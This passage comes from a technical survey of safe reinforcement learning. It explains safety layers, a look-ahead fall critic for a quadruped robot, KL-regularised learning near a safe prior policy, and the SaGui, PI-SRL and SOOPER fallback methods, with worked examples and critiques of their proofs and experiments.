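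The first way treats the layer as part of the environment, much as Recovery RL does when it stores the proposed action. The critic then learns that all proposals along the line are equally good. Its slope in that direction is zero, so the actor gets no information about which way the safe actions lie. The second way treats the layer as part of the policy and calculates the actor's gradient through the correction. For the linear layer, the derivative of the corrected action with respect to the proposal is

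$$I - \frac{g g^\top}{g^\top g}$$

Multiplying this matrix by $g$ gives zero. The critic may correctly estimate that a gentler action would be better, but this information never reaches the actor.

Neither problem changes what the best policy would achieve. Markgraf and colleagues prove that both ways have the same optimal value. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) also shows that a policy trained without any knowledge of the filter can eventually do as well as one trained with the constraints in mind. In practice, though, aliasing can stop the agent from reaching that performance. In Kushwaha and Biron's cart-pole experiments, 4 of 10 runs never learned the task. In one of these failed runs, the filter mapped 55% of the action range to a single action, and the critic's estimates varied by less than 0.001 across the whole range, compared with 1.14 in a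 successful run.

Markgraf and colleagues tested both ways with TD3 on four control tasks. Calculating gradients through the layer led to several runs that failed to converge, whereas treating the layer as part of the environment did not. They attribute the second result to the critic's inaccuracy, because an imperfect critic is rarely exactly flat and so still gives the actor some gradient. The stalled runs on the cart show that this gradient is not always enough.

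The usual remedy is to subtract from the reward a penalty proportional to the squared distance between the proposed and executed actions. This restores a slope towards the safe actions, and it fixed all four stalled runs. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022), a survey with its own experiments, also found that such a penalty worked best, especially for methods that move an action to the nearest safe one. It still recommends against those methods, because they were complex to implement and intervened more often than methods that replace the action outright.

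Another option is to add the distance directly to the actor's training loss. This needs no change to the reward, but it has no further effect once a proposal reaches the edge of the safe set. With a penalty in the reward, the actor also learns to avoid future corrections, which can move its proposals further inside the set. Markgraf and colleagues found the loss term more effective in a navigation task, where the best route runs close to obstacles. They found a critic that predicts future penalties more effective when safety and the task require similar actions.

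### A signal that looks ahead

A walking robot may have no sensor reading that shows how close it is to falling, as distance to a wall shows how close a robot is to a collision. A scuffed foot can also cause a fall several steps later, when a one-step correction is too late. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (Ju, Peters and Arenz, 2026) therefore replaces the measured signal with a critic that predicts whether the robot will stay upright for the next $H$ time steps.

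The labels come from completed runs. If the robot falls at step 100 and $H$ is 25, the states from step 76 to step 99 count as unsafe. States with no fall within the horizon count as safe. An unsafe state $n$ steps before the fall has a weight of $0.95^n$ in training, because an earlier state is weaker evidence of danger. Unlike the critic in Recovery RL, this one does not learn from its own estimates of later states, so errors cannot spread backwards through a Bellman equation. But the labels depend on the policy that was running at the time, so a state that led to a fall under a poor early policy may be harmless under a better one.

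A second loss makes the critic's score change gradually, so that the safety layer has time to act. In a safe stretch, the score's distance above the 0.5 threshold can shrink by at most half in one step, so a score of 0.9 can drop only as far as 0.7. In unsafe states, the loss penalizes increases that bring the score back above the threshold.

Five critics with different starting weights make separate predictions, and the method averages the lowest 40% of them. If the five predict 0.95, 0.90, 0.85, 0.60 and 0.40, the combined score is 0.50 instead of the ordinary mean of 0.74. This guards against a single overconfident critic in unfamiliar states, though not against all five making the same mistake.

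As the policy improves, falls become rare, and the critics could get worse at predicting them. To prevent this, Ju and colleagues keep safe and unsafe examples in separate buffers and draw 80% of each training batch from the unsafe one. This makes the critics overestimate the risk. If 5% of states in real runs lead to a fall, a rating of 50% would correspond to a true risk of just over 2%, even after allowing for the lower weights of early states. The score is therefore better treated as a cautious warning than as a probability.

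The correction works like the one Dalal and colleagues derived, with the slope of the critic's score in place of the sensitivity. The layer requires the score to stay at least halfway between its last value and the threshold. If $k$ is the shortfall, $q$ the slope of the score with respect to the action and $\sigma$ the disagreement among the critics, the corrected action is

$$a^* = \mu + \frac{k}{q^\top q + \sigma^2/\lambda_s}\, q$$

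Suppose the last score was 0.9, so the layer requires 0.7, and the critics give the proposed action a score of 0.6. With a slope of (0.2, −0.1), the layer adds (0.4, −0.2) to the action. The layer intervenes because the score is falling too fast, even though 0.6 is above the threshold.

The term with $\sigma$ makes corrections smaller when the critics disagree, which seems backwards for a safety method, but it has little effect at the chosen $\lambda_s = 1000$. In this example, a disagreement of 0.3 adds only 0.00009 to a denominator of 0.05. The term matters mainly when the slope is close to zero, because the formula would otherwise produce very large corrections.

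The policy learns through PPO, with an extra anticipation loss that trains it to need fewer corrections. This loss is the squared distance between the policy's average action and the corrected one. According to Markgraf and colleagues, a loss of this kind can move the policy's proposed actions only as far as the edge of the safe set.

### A four-legged robot under noise and pushes

Ju and colleagues mainly tested how robust the trained robot is, not how often it falls while learning. The critic starts untrained and learns from the robot's own falls, which do no damage in a simulator. Using it as a safety prior would require keeping the trained critic while the robot learns something new, which they did not try.

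The experiments used a simulated Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot, trained on flat ground and tested on flat and uneven ground. The tests used two kinds of disturbance, noise with a standard deviation of half the action range and sudden pushes twice as strong as in training, and varied how often each occurred. The experiments compared PPO alone, PPO with a learned one-step safety layer, and the new method.

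With action noise, PPO alone nearly always failed, even at low noise rates. Both safety layers helped a great deal, and the new method had the highest success rates, particularly when noise was frequent. With pushes, success rates fell more gradually for all three methods, and the ranking was the same. The paper plots these results as curves and doesn't give exact success rates.

The evaluation numerically compares the critic's fall predictions with those of SafeFall, an existing method that predicts when a humanoid robot will fall so that the robot can protect itself. Both predictors were tested on the four-legged robot as it was pushed.

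| Measure | New critic, flat | SafeFall, flat | New critic, uneven | SafeFall, uneven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warning before a fall (steps) | 30.0 | 12.1 | 24.8 | 16.8 |
| Missed falls | 8.0% | 16.8% | 17.6% | 24.8% |
| False alarms | 7.4% | 1.6% | 6.1% | 1.3% |

At 50 steps per second, the new critic gave about 0.6 seconds of warning on flat ground and 0.5 on uneven ground, compared with 0.24 and 0.34 for SafeFall. Much of this advantage probably comes from the labels, since SafeFall treats only the last 0.1 seconds before a fall as definitely unsafe. The new critic missed fewer falls but raised over four times as many false alarms. The reported accuracy on flat ground, about 62% for both predictors, is hard to reconcile with the error rates of 8.0% and 7.4%, which would normally mean that over 90% of predictions were right.

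The researchers also compared horizons of 1, 10, 25 and 50 steps, with five runs each. With a one-step horizon, the robot failed more often under strong disturbances because the layer reacted too late. With 50 steps, the critic was harder to train and often too cautious, which reduced the reward and sometimes the success rate. A horizon of 25 steps, or half a second, was best or close to best in most conditions. However, the paper's list of settings gives a horizon of 5, so it is unclear which value produced the main results.

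## Learning close to a policy that stays in safe states

A safety critic learns from failures, so it isn't useful until some have occurred. *Safe-Support Q-Learning* (Lim, Jeong and Lee, 2026) sets the stricter requirement that the agent never visit an unsafe state during training. The agent starts with a prior policy that stays in safe states but may be mediocre at the task. Only this policy acts in the environment, and the agent learns a better policy from the resulting data. An earlier method, SaGui ("safe guide"), also lets the policy being learned act in the environment and allows a limited amount of unsafe behavior.

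### Learning without examples of danger

An agent that has only visited safe states has no data on which actions are dangerous. Suppose a cart has to keep a pole upright, and the data come from a controller that never lets the pole lean more than a few degrees. Every transition has a risk of zero, so an ordinary safety critic could rate any action as harmless. A Q-function has a similar problem, because the maximum in the usual Bellman target can select an overestimated value for a hard push that the controller never made.

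Lim and colleagues replace this maximum with a compromise between high Q-values and closeness to the prior policy $\pi_b$:

$$y = r + \gamma \max_{\pi} \Big\{ \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi}[Q(s',a)] - \lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid s') \,\|\, \pi_b(\cdot \mid s')\big) \Big\}$$

The last term is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of $\ln(\pi/\pi_b)$ over the actions of $\pi$. It is zero when the two policies are identical and large when $\pi$ often takes actions that are rare under $\pi_b$. The temperature $\lambda$ sets how much it counts. The maximisation has an exact solution, which turns the target into

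$$y = r + \gamma \lambda \ln \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi_b(\cdot \mid s')}\left[\exp\left(\frac{Q(s',a)}{\lambda}\right)\right]$$

The agent no longer has to search for the best action. It averages exponentiated Q-values over the actions that the prior policy would take, then uses the logarithm to return to the original scale. With continuous actions the average is an integral, so the agent estimates it from $N$ actions sampled from the prior policy:

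$$y \approx r + \gamma \lambda \ln \frac{e^{Q(s',a_1)/\lambda} + \dots + e^{Q(s',a_N)/\lambda}}{N}$$

In this calculation, Lim and colleagues smooth $\pi_b$ slightly so that every action has a positive probability. They don't use the smoothed version to choose actions in the environment. If $\pi_b$ were uniform, the method would reduce to soft Q-learning, which rewards randomness much as SAC does.

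Suppose the agent samples three actions with Q-values of 1, 2 and 6. Dividing these by a temperature of 10 and exponentiating gives 1.11, 1.22 and 1.82. Their average is 1.38, and ten times its logarithm gives the next state a value of 3.24, close to the mean of 3. At a temperature of 0.1, the largest exponential is so much larger than the others that the value is $6 - 0.1 \ln 3 = 5.89$, close to the maximum.

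The temperature also determines how much an error affects the value. If the third action is really worth 2, the overestimate raises the value by 1.56 at the high temperature and by 3.93 at the low one. Sampling from the prior policy gives some protection at any temperature, because the samples seldom include a push that the controller would almost never make.

### Extracting a better policy

Once the Q-function has finished training, Lim and colleagues freeze it and derive the new policy from it:

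$$\pi^*(a \mid s) \propto \pi_b(a \mid s)\, \exp\left(\frac{Q(s,a)}{\lambda}\right)$$

If the three actions in the example were the only ones and equally likely under the prior policy, the best would get a probability of 44% at the high temperature and practically 100% at the low one. With continuous actions, normalising these probabilities is intractable, so the agent trains a Gaussian policy with mean $\mu(s)$ to approximate them. When the prior policy has mean $\mu_b(s)$ and fixed noise $\sigma_b$, the loss for a sampled state $s$ and noise $w$ is

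$$\frac{\lVert \mu(s) + w - \mu_b(s) \rVert^2}{2\sigma_b^2} - \frac{Q(s, \mu(s) + w)}{\lambda}$$

The first term keeps the new policy near the prior policy, and the second favours high Q-values. If the Q-value rises by $g$ per unit of action, the mean moves by $\sigma_b^2 g / \lambda$, where $\sigma_b$ is the prior policy's standard deviation and $\lambda$ is the temperature. With $\sigma_b = 0.1$ and $g = 5$, a temperature of 1 moves the mean by 0.05, or half a standard deviation. A temperature of 0.1 moves it by 0.5, or five standard deviations. The prior policy would sample an action that far from its mean less than once in a million steps, so the Q-value there is based entirely on extrapolation.

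The KL term therefore penalizes unusual actions without forbidding them. A policy that always takes an action the prior policy takes one time in a thousand incurs a penalty of $\lambda \ln 1000 \approx 6.9\lambda$ per step, and a large enough overestimate of the action's Q-value can outweigh this. Lim and colleagues also draw the states for this training step from a Gaussian distribution instead of the recorded data. The prior policy may never visit some of these states, and the Q-values there are again extrapolations.

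### An imitated controller or a safe dataset

In a small problem, an engineer can list the unsafe actions in each state and give them zero probability. For the cart and pole, Lim and colleagues used a PID (proportional–integral–derivative) controller, a standard feedback rule that responds to the size, history and rate of change of an error. They trained a neural network to imitate the controller, adding noise to vary the actions in the data. This network controlled the cart while the Q-function learned.

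The other source is a dataset of safe transitions. A network learns to give high probability to the recorded actions and serves only as the reference policy in the KL term. The agent learns entirely from the recordings. Lim and colleagues acknowledge that this network could not strictly guarantee safety if it chose the actions, because even after being fitted to safe data, it may still have some probability of leaving the safe states. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Minimal Supervision* (2025) points out more generally that the available demonstrations often limit what an agent can learn about safety from recorded data.

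The imitated controller has the same weakness, and it takes actions in the environment. Even if an engineer has proved the original controller safe, the proof doesn't cover the added noise or a network that approximates the controller. Lim and colleagues assume that the resulting trajectories stay in the safe set, but allow for a small probability of visiting unsafe states in practice.

Staying close to an imitation can also preserve its mistakes. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, prove that a policy can have an arbitrarily small KL divergence from an imitation and an infinite KL divergence from the trusted policy being imitated. Suppose the trusted controller never makes a certain dangerous push, but its imitator makes it with probability 0.001 at each step. A new policy that matches the imitator exactly has zero divergence from it, yet has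 a 39% chance of making the push at least once in 500 steps.

### When small deviations build up

Actions close to safe ones keep the agent in safe states only if the effects of small deviations die out. Suppose each imperfect action adds 0.01° to the lean of the pole. If the policy also removes a tenth of the existing lean at every step, the total never exceeds 0.1°. If the lean instead grows by a tenth per step, it passes 9° after 48 steps, even though each action still adds only 0.01°.

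*The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) shows that this can happen even in systems where disturbances die out on their own. It constructs problems in which a smooth, deterministic imitator of a smooth, deterministic expert makes errors that grow exponentially with episode length. The result also covers reinforcement learning from recorded expert data. For unstable systems, such as a pole on a cart, the paper proves that no method can rule out such growth using expert data alone.

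They also show that simple imitation works if the expert stabilises the system and its recorded trajectories are spread widely enough, because the data then include recoveries from deviations. The noise in Lim and colleagues' prior policy should help for this reason, although more noise makes collecting the data riskier. An engineer who has the original controller can also compute its response in any state where the imitator makes mistakes, which a fixed dataset doesn't allow.

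Experiments confirm that a policy trained only on safe data can still be unsafe. In *Certified Safety Curation* (2026), policies that imitated only the truly safe recordings had average costs of 32.9 and 44.2 on two navigation tasks, against a budget of 25. *Lyapunov Density Models* (2022) addresses the problem with a function that accounts for how common a state is in the data and where the system will go next. A controller can use this function to keep the system near the data for a whole trajectory. An ordinary density model, which measures only how common each state is, does not ensure this.

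The KL term can hinder learning once the agent has left familiar states. For Gaussian policies, it grows with the squared difference between the two policies' means, divided by the variance of the reference policy. Rudner, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations*, found that when a neural network predicts this variance, it shrinks in states far from the demonstrations, although it should grow. A tenfold drop in the standard deviation makes the pull towards the reference action 100 times stronger, and in an unfamiliar state that action is little more than a guess. Learning became slow and unstable as a result.

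The version of Lim and colleagues' prior policy that predicts its own variance is vulnerable to this problem. Fixed noise prevents the collapse but pulls the agent as strongly towards a bad guess as towards a good one. Rudner and colleagues instead used a Gaussian process, a model whose uncertainty grows away from its data, and learning improved greatly. The drawback for safety is that the pull weakens away from the data, giving the agent more freedom where its Q-values are least reliable.

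### Results on the frozen lake and the cart

Lim and colleagues first tested their method on a discrete problem, a 4 by 4 frozen lake with holes. The agent earns a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise, even if it falls into a hole. They trained their method and ordinary Q-learning with the same safe prior policy. Both learned to reach the goal more often than the prior policy did, but their method learned faster and varied less over five runs.

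The reward makes this an easy test of safety. Neither agent ever tried a move into a hole, so those moves kept their initial Q-value of zero. Since no reward is negative, zero is also the lowest possible value, so these untried moves could never rank above a safe move. If each move had a reward of -0.1, as in Karimpanal and colleagues' grid, a move into a hole could have a higher Q-value than any safe move when the agent is far from the goal.

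In the cart-pole task, the agent earns a reward of 1 per step for up to 500 steps. The episode ends early if the pole leans more than 12° or the cart goes out of bounds, and Lim and colleagues count any lean beyond 9° as unsafe. They compared their method with DQN and up to five algorithms designed to learn from recorded data, all using the same prior policy. They plot the results as curves and don't give exact violation rates.

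With discrete pushes, the new method reached the maximum return, while most of the other algorithms failed or were unstable. With continuous forces and the imitated controller, it learned steadily, and two of the others reached similar returns. With continuous forces and the dataset, its returns were low, and some of the others did better. Lim and colleagues attribute this to a poor estimate of the prior policy, which left the agent too cautious.

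To compare safety, the paper groups the policies saved during training by return. At most levels of return, the new method had smaller maximum leans and fewer episodes with a lean beyond 9° than the other algorithms. Near a return of 500, it had the lowest share of unsafe episodes in almost every setting. This supports the claim that its policies are safer than those of the other algorithms, but none of those algorithms is designed to avoid unsafe states. The paper also doesn't compare the method with a safety critic or a safety layer.

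The task creates little conflict between safety and reward. The pole passes 9° before a fall ends the episode, so an agent that learns to get more reward also learns to be safer. A robot whose shortest route runs beside a hazard would be a harder test. The requirement of safe training concerns how often the noisy prior policy let the pole pass 9° while collecting data, but the evaluation doesn't report this.

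### SaGui: a guide trained without the target reward

SaGui separates learning to be safe from learning the task. *Training and Transferring Safe Policies in Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Simão and colleagues, 2022) trains a guide policy in a simulator or laboratory that supplies costs but no task reward. The guide earns a bonus for the distance it moves at each step and for acting randomly, but it must keep its costs within a budget. A guide trained with only the randomness bonus was safe but explored a smaller area, and a student policy learning from it took longer to find a good policy.

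The student then learns the target task with the reward

$$r + \beta \ln \pi_{\text{guide}}(a \mid s)$$

so it earns more for actions that the guide would probably take. The weight $\beta$ is the student's Lagrangian penalty coefficient on cost, which falls once the student is within its budget. The student therefore imitates the guide closely at first and departs from it as its own behaviour becomes safe. In Lim and colleagues' method, by contrast, the pull towards the prior policy does not depend on how safe the new policy has become.

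Yang and colleagues tried two ways of dividing control between student and guide. In one, the guide's share of the actions declines steadily over training. In the other, called control-switch, the student starts every episode, and the guide takes over after the first unsafe step and keeps control until the episode ends. Control-switch suits a cost budget, which allows a few unsafe steps. It would be no use where the first violation destroys the robot, but switching to a safe policy based on predicted risk could still help there.

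The experiments used Safety Gym with episodes of 1,000 steps and ten runs per method. The three environments had a point robot with one fixed hazard, a car with four fixed hazards and four fragile vases, and a point robot with eight hazards and a vase in random places. The cost budgets were 5, 8 and 25 per episode.

The fuller account, *Reinforcement Learning by Guided Safe Exploration* (Yang, Simão and colleagues, 2023), reports that only SaGui with control-switch and EGPO (expert guided policy optimization) behaved safely throughout training in all three environments. EGPO had an expert already trained on the target task, and its student did not become safe on its own. SAC-Lagrangian and constrained policy optimization exceeded the safety limit early in training and never became safe in the environment with eight hazards. SaGui with the steadily declining guide was unsafe in the two harder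 environments.

Tests on the single-hazard task suggest that the guide's takeovers did more for safety than imitation did. When the student acted alone but still received the imitation bonus, it exceeded the budget early in training. Changing the schedule for the bonus's weight affected how fast the student learned but not how safe it was. *Bayesian Controller Fusion* (2021) likewise concludes that KL regularisation gives limited safety guarantees during training. The student also needed to act during training. When only the guide acted, the data were safe, but the student did not learn a safe and effective policy.

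Further training of a pretrained policy worked less well than teaching a new student. Yang and colleagues pretrained SAC-Lagrangian and constrained policy optimization with the movement bonus before giving them the target reward, but this did not make their training safe and sometimes made it worse. *SafeAdapt* (2026) keeps the network's parameters within a certified region around the original policy during further training. The adapted policy is then at least as safe as the original in the source task, but the guarantee doesn't extend to new hazards in the target task.

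Yang and colleagues prove that a SaGui guide that is safe in the source task is also safe in the target task under three conditions. The two tasks must have the same actions, the target's cost budget must be at least as large as the source's, and ignoring the target's extra information must not change the expected cost of any action. Their robot tasks meet the last condition because the guide ignores the sensor that locates the goal. A heavier load or a new kind of hazard could violate that condition.

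The theorem also assumes that the guide is safe, but a learned guide may be unsafe in states it seldom visited. *Learning to explore when mistakes are not allowed* (2025), which also relies on a pretrained safety policy, traced most of its failures to regions where that policy had too little training. Yang and colleagues exclude violations during the guide's training from their results, arguing that this training happens in a controlled environment and that one guide can serve many later tasks.

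## Falling back on a safe policy: PI-SRL and SOOPER

SaGui's control-switch hands control to the guide only after the first unsafe step. PI-SRL (policy improvement through safe reinforcement learning) and SOOPER (safe online optimism for pessimistic expansion in RL) switch to a safe policy earlier. PI-SRL switches when the agent reaches a state unlike any known state, and SOOPER switches when the next action could push the episode's cost over its budget.

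### PI-SRL and the distance to the nearest known state

García and Fernández (2012), in *Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning*, start from a safe but mediocre controller, such as a hand-written program. The agent first learns to imitate it by storing cases. Each case holds a state, the action taken there and an estimate of the state's value. In a new state $s$, the agent finds the stored state $s_i$ with the smallest Euclidean distance

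$$\text{dist}(s, s_i) = \sqrt{\sum_j (s_j - s_{i,j})^2}$$

If this distance is within a threshold $\theta$, the state counts as known and the agent repeats the stored action. Otherwise the controller chooses the action, and the agent stores it as a new case. The threshold is the average distance between consecutive states when the controller runs.

Once the imitation works, the agent adds Gaussian noise to the stored actions to look for better ones. If the noise takes it into an unknown state, the controller takes over until the agent returns to a known one. A noisy action replaces the stored one only if it turned out better than expected and the episode's total reward came within 5% of the best so far.

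García and Fernández tested this in simulation on parking a car, balancing a pole, hovering a helicopter and managing a company, with ten runs each. The amount of noise controls the trade-off between safety and improvement. At the noise level that earned the most reward, the car hit something in an average of 79 out of 500 parking attempts. With a hundredth of that noise, the car never hit anything, but it barely improved on the controller. The helicopter's total reward over 5,000 episodes was −76 million. An algorithm that had won a helicopter competition in 2009 did slightly better, at −71 million, but crashed far more often. With a tenth of the noise, García and Fernández's helicopter never crashed, but its total reward fell to −180 million.

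Karimpanal and colleagues object that Euclidean distance may be a poor measure of similarity in many situations. It can also be a poor measure of danger. Suppose a car can brake at 1.25 m/s², and one of its stored states is 0.5 m from a wall at 1 m/s, where it needs 0.4 m to stop. A state 0.8 m from the wall at the same speed is safer. In a state 0.5 m from the wall at 1.3 m/s, the car needs 0.68 m to stop, so it can't avoid the wall by braking. Both states are at a distance of 0.3 from the stored state, so any distance threshold accepts both or rejects both.

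García and Fernández acknowledge that the agent will often fail if the known states extend up to the dangerous ones. The controller may also be unable to help by the time the agent reaches an unknown state. When they tripled the random disturbance in the steering, the car kept colliding even without exploration noise.

### SOOPER's forecast of cost

SOOPER, published by Wendl and colleagues in January 2026, checks an action's cost before the agent takes it. Besides its prior policy, the agent has a learned dynamics model consisting of several neural networks that each predict the next state. The average of their predictions is the forecast, and their disagreement $\sigma_n$ measures how uncertain that forecast is in episode $n$.

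With this model, the agent learns a pessimistic Q-function for cost:

$$Q_c(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k \big(c(s_k,a_k) + \lambda \lVert \sigma_n(s_k,a_k) \rVert\big)\Big]$$

Here the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ and the prior policy chooses every action after that. The second term adds a penalty wherever the model is uncertain. $Q_c$ is therefore a conservative estimate of the cost the rest of the episode would incur if the agent took one more action and then handed control to the prior policy.

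The agent keeps a running total $c_{<t}$ of the discounted cost it has already incurred. It takes its own action at step $t$ only if

$$c_{<t} + \gamma^t Q_c(s_t,a_t) < d$$

where $d$ is the budget. Otherwise the prior policy takes over and keeps control until the end of the episode.

Suppose the budget is 25, the cost so far is 14, and the discount $\gamma^t$ is 0.9. The table shows three possible forecasts for the same action.

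| Predicted future cost | Uncertainty penalty | $Q_c$ | Total | Who acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 3 | 10 | 23.0 | The agent |
| 9 | 4 | 13 | 25.7 | The prior policy |
| 9 | 2 | 11 | 23.9 | The agent |

The last two rows differ only in the model's uncertainty about this part of the environment. An action that is forbidden now can be permitted once more data has halved that uncertainty, even though its predicted cost is the same. The set of permitted behaviours therefore grows without anyone having to list them.

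SOOPER's forecast also accounts for the prior policy's weaknesses, whereas PI-SRL assumes that its controller can cope with unknown states. If SOOPER's prior policy would handle an unusual state badly, a good model predicts the resulting cost, and the agent hands over control before reaching that state. Judging an action by what the prior policy could still achieve also avoids the problem with critics that evaluate a half-trained agent, as in the example of the learner driver and the instructor.

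The uncertainty penalty is still a kind of novelty measure, because it adds up the model's uncertainty about every part of the state, whether or not that part is relevant to safety. Unlike PI-SRL's threshold, it doesn't trigger a handover on its own, so an agent can enter an unfamiliar area if it has enough of its budget left.

### Learning to do without the prior policy

The check makes the agent safe but doesn't teach it to perform well. If the agent keeps proposing to drive through the obstacles, the prior policy will keep taking control, and the agent will never do much better than that policy.

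Wendl and colleagues solve this by training the agent inside the learned model. There, an action that fails the same check instead ends the simulated episode, and the agent receives a final reward equal to a pessimistic estimate of what the prior policy would have earned from that point on.

Suppose the prior policy would earn 5 from the current state by going around some obstacles. A straight path through them would earn 12, but it fails the check, so the prior policy takes over and the agent gets only 5. A narrow gap between the obstacles passes the check at every step and earns 8, so the agent learns to take it. If the gap earned only 3, the agent would do best to trigger the handover and accept the 5. The agent therefore has a reason to avoid the handover exactly when it can do better than the prior policy within the budget.

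This design also removes the constraint from the learning problem. The agent maximises reward in a simulation that sometimes ends early, so an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm can train it. The agent can try dangerous behaviour in the simulation without causing harm.

In an ablation, agents trained without these early endings still incurred high costs on two tasks, swinging up a pole on a cart and driving a race car. They could not learn which actions would trigger a handover. With the early endings, handovers became rarer during training. Another variant kept the check but trained the agent in the model with CRPO, an algorithm for constrained problems. It was also safe, but learned more slowly and ended with less reward on every task.

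The agent must also collect data that make the model more certain, or the permitted behaviour will stop growing. SOOPER therefore adds a bonus for uncertainty to the simulated reward $\tilde r$:

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t \big(\tilde r(s_t,a_t) + (\lambda_{\text{explore}} + \lambda_{\text{expand}}) \lVert \sigma_n(s_t,a_t) \rVert\big)\Big]$$

The first weight is for finding more reward, and the second is for making more policies provably safe. The quantity treated as a cost in the check is a reward here, so the agent seeks out the least familiar states it can visit without losing control. The right bonus size has to be found by trial. On the cart task, a small bonus led to too little exploration, while a large one wasted early episodes on gathering information.

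### The safety theorem and a gap in its proof

Wendl and colleagues state that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the expected discounted cost stays within the budget in every episode. This requires several assumptions:

- The environment adds Gaussian noise to each new state.
- The dynamics, reward and cost change smoothly, at rates no greater than known constants.
- The uncertainty is calibrated, so that the true dynamics always lie within a known multiple of $\sigma_n$ of the model's average prediction.
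- The prior policy meets the budget under every model that is plausible at the start.

The idea of the proof is that the agent can always fall back on the prior policy safely, as long as every action leaves it in a state from which that policy could finish the episode within the budget.

However, the argument has a gap when outcomes are random. Suppose, ignoring discounting, that an action is equally likely to lead to a state from which the prior policy would incur a cost of 20 or to one from which it would incur 28. The average is 24, which is within the budget of 25, so the action passes the check. After the worse outcome, the prior policy takes over and the episode's total cost is 28. After the better outcome, the agent may keep exploring until the total is just under 25. The average total is then about 26.5, which is over the budget even with a perfect model.

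The proof doesn't account for this because it bounds the cost of an episode with a handover by the average over all outcomes of the previous action, while handovers happen mostly after bad outcomes. Gaussian noise has the same effect as the coin toss in the example, since the agent can use up the budget that a good outcome saves, and that saving then can't offset the extra cost of a bad one. The excess should be small in a system with little noise and is zero in a deterministic one. Engineers could also set the budget somewhat below the real limit to allow for it.

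SOOPER also can't simply switch from a limit on expected cost to a stricter requirement. With a budget of zero, the prior policy would always act, because costs and penalties are never negative and so no action could pass the check. A tiny budget would be almost as restrictive, because the uncertainty penalties for the rest of the episode would have to add up to less than that budget before the agent could choose any action itself. Wendl and colleagues leave constraints that hold with high probability in particular states to future work.

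### The regret theorem

The second theorem is about how much reward the agent gives up while it learns. The regret $R(N)$ is the total shortfall over $N$ episodes compared with the best policy that meets the constraint. Wendl and colleagues derive the bound

$$R(N) \le \mathcal{O}\big(\Gamma_{N \log N}^{7/2} \sqrt{N}\big)$$

where $\Gamma$, the maximum information gain, measures how much there is to learn about the dynamics. If $\Gamma$ stayed constant, the average shortfall per episode would fall in proportion to $1/\sqrt{N}$, so a hundred times as many episodes would make it ten times smaller.

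$\Gamma$ grows with the amount of data, and the bound is useful only if $\Gamma$ grows more slowly than $N^{1/7}$. It does for very smooth dynamics, where it grows like a power of $\log N$. For rougher dynamics, $\Gamma$ can grow too fast for the theorem to imply that the agent approaches the best policy.

The bound also hides a very large constant. At first, the check may reject the actions of the best policy because the model is too uncertain about them. The proof relies on the noise in the prior policy to try similar actions now and then, and so to reduce that uncertainty. The constant therefore contains the factor

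$$\exp\left(\frac{D^2}{2\sigma_a^2}\right)$$

where $\sigma_a$ is the standard deviation of the prior policy's noise and $D$ the greatest possible distance between two actions. For a car with steering and throttle, each ranging from −1 to 1, $D^2$ is 8. With a standard deviation of 0.5, the factor is about 9 million. With 0.1 it is about $10^{173}$. The same factor appears in the theoretical value of $\lambda_{\text{expand}}$, so nobody could use that value in practice.

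To converge to the best policy, SOOPER also needs a prior policy whose expected cost is no higher than the best policy's from any starting state. A cautious policy trained for one part of the environment may fail this condition elsewhere. If it does, SOOPER converges to the best policy it can reach while the prior policy can still keep the agent safe.

### From the theorems to neural networks

The experiments don't meet the conditions of the theorems. The cost in Safety Gym jumps from 0 to 1 at the edge of a hazard, so it isn't smooth. The reward also jumps, by 1, when the robot comes within 0.3 of the goal. The theorems bound the discounted cost, but the experiments measure the undiscounted total.

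Calibration matters most for safety, and disagreement within an ensemble of networks doesn't reveal a mistake that all its members share. Wendl and colleagues found the disagreement reliable in practice, but nothing guarantees that the truth lies within a known multiple of it. The practical version also has to learn the cost function and $Q_c$. The theory extends to learned costs, but it doesn't cover errors from training $Q_c$ with a neural network.

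The theoretical penalty weight is another casualty of the move to practice. It is

$$\lambda = \bar C\, \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\, \frac{(1+\sqrt{d_S})\,\beta}{\sigma}$$

where $d_S$ is the number of state variables, $\beta$ the calibration multiple, $\sigma$ the standard deviation of the noise, and $\bar C$ a constant at least as large as the greatest cost per step. With $\gamma = 0.99$, $d_S = 4$, $\beta = 2$, $\sigma = 0.1$ and $\bar C = 1$, this gives a weight of 5,940. A constant uncertainty of only 0.00004 would use up almost the whole of a budget of 25. An agent with this weight would hardly ever get to act, so the experimenters set it by hand. On the cart task, larger weights made the agent keep to its constraint more consistently, and smaller ones earned more reward.

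Some of the assumptions seem to matter less than the theory suggests. In a robustness test, random noise shifted every action by up to 0.25, on a scale from −1 to 1. The noise was uniform rather than Gaussian, and it entered through the actuators instead of being added to the state. Although the prior policies had trained without it, SOOPER still met its constraints on all five main tasks, with no loss of performance.

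No comparable experiment tested the assumption that the prior policy is safe. One experiment started SOOPER from three prior policies with different levels of caution, and it reached optimal performance with each, but all three were cautious enough to be safe. It is therefore unknown how badly SOOPER would do with a prior policy that breaks the constraint. The check should reject the agent's own actions when $Q_c$ correctly predicts trouble, but it can only hand control to the same unsafe prior policy.

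### Five tasks with altered dynamics

For the main experiment, Wendl and colleagues trained prior policies in simulations that differed physically from the target task. Three of the tasks come from RWRL, a suite designed to reproduce the difficulties of real-world reinforcement learning.

| Task | Safety requirement | What differed from the target task |
|---|---|---|
| Swinging up a pole on a cart | Limits on the cart's position | Pole length, motor gearing |
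| Two-legged walker | Limits on joint speeds | Torso length, motor gearing |
| Humanoid walking | Limits on joint positions | Friction, hip gearing |
| Safety Gym point robot | Avoid hazards and vases | Gearing for driving and turning |
| Race car | Avoid obstacles, stay in the arena | A simpler physical model that ignored how tyres interact with the ground |

The training method for the prior policies randomly varied the physical parameters and added a cost wherever the variants predicted different next states. This made the policies cautious where those differences could matter.

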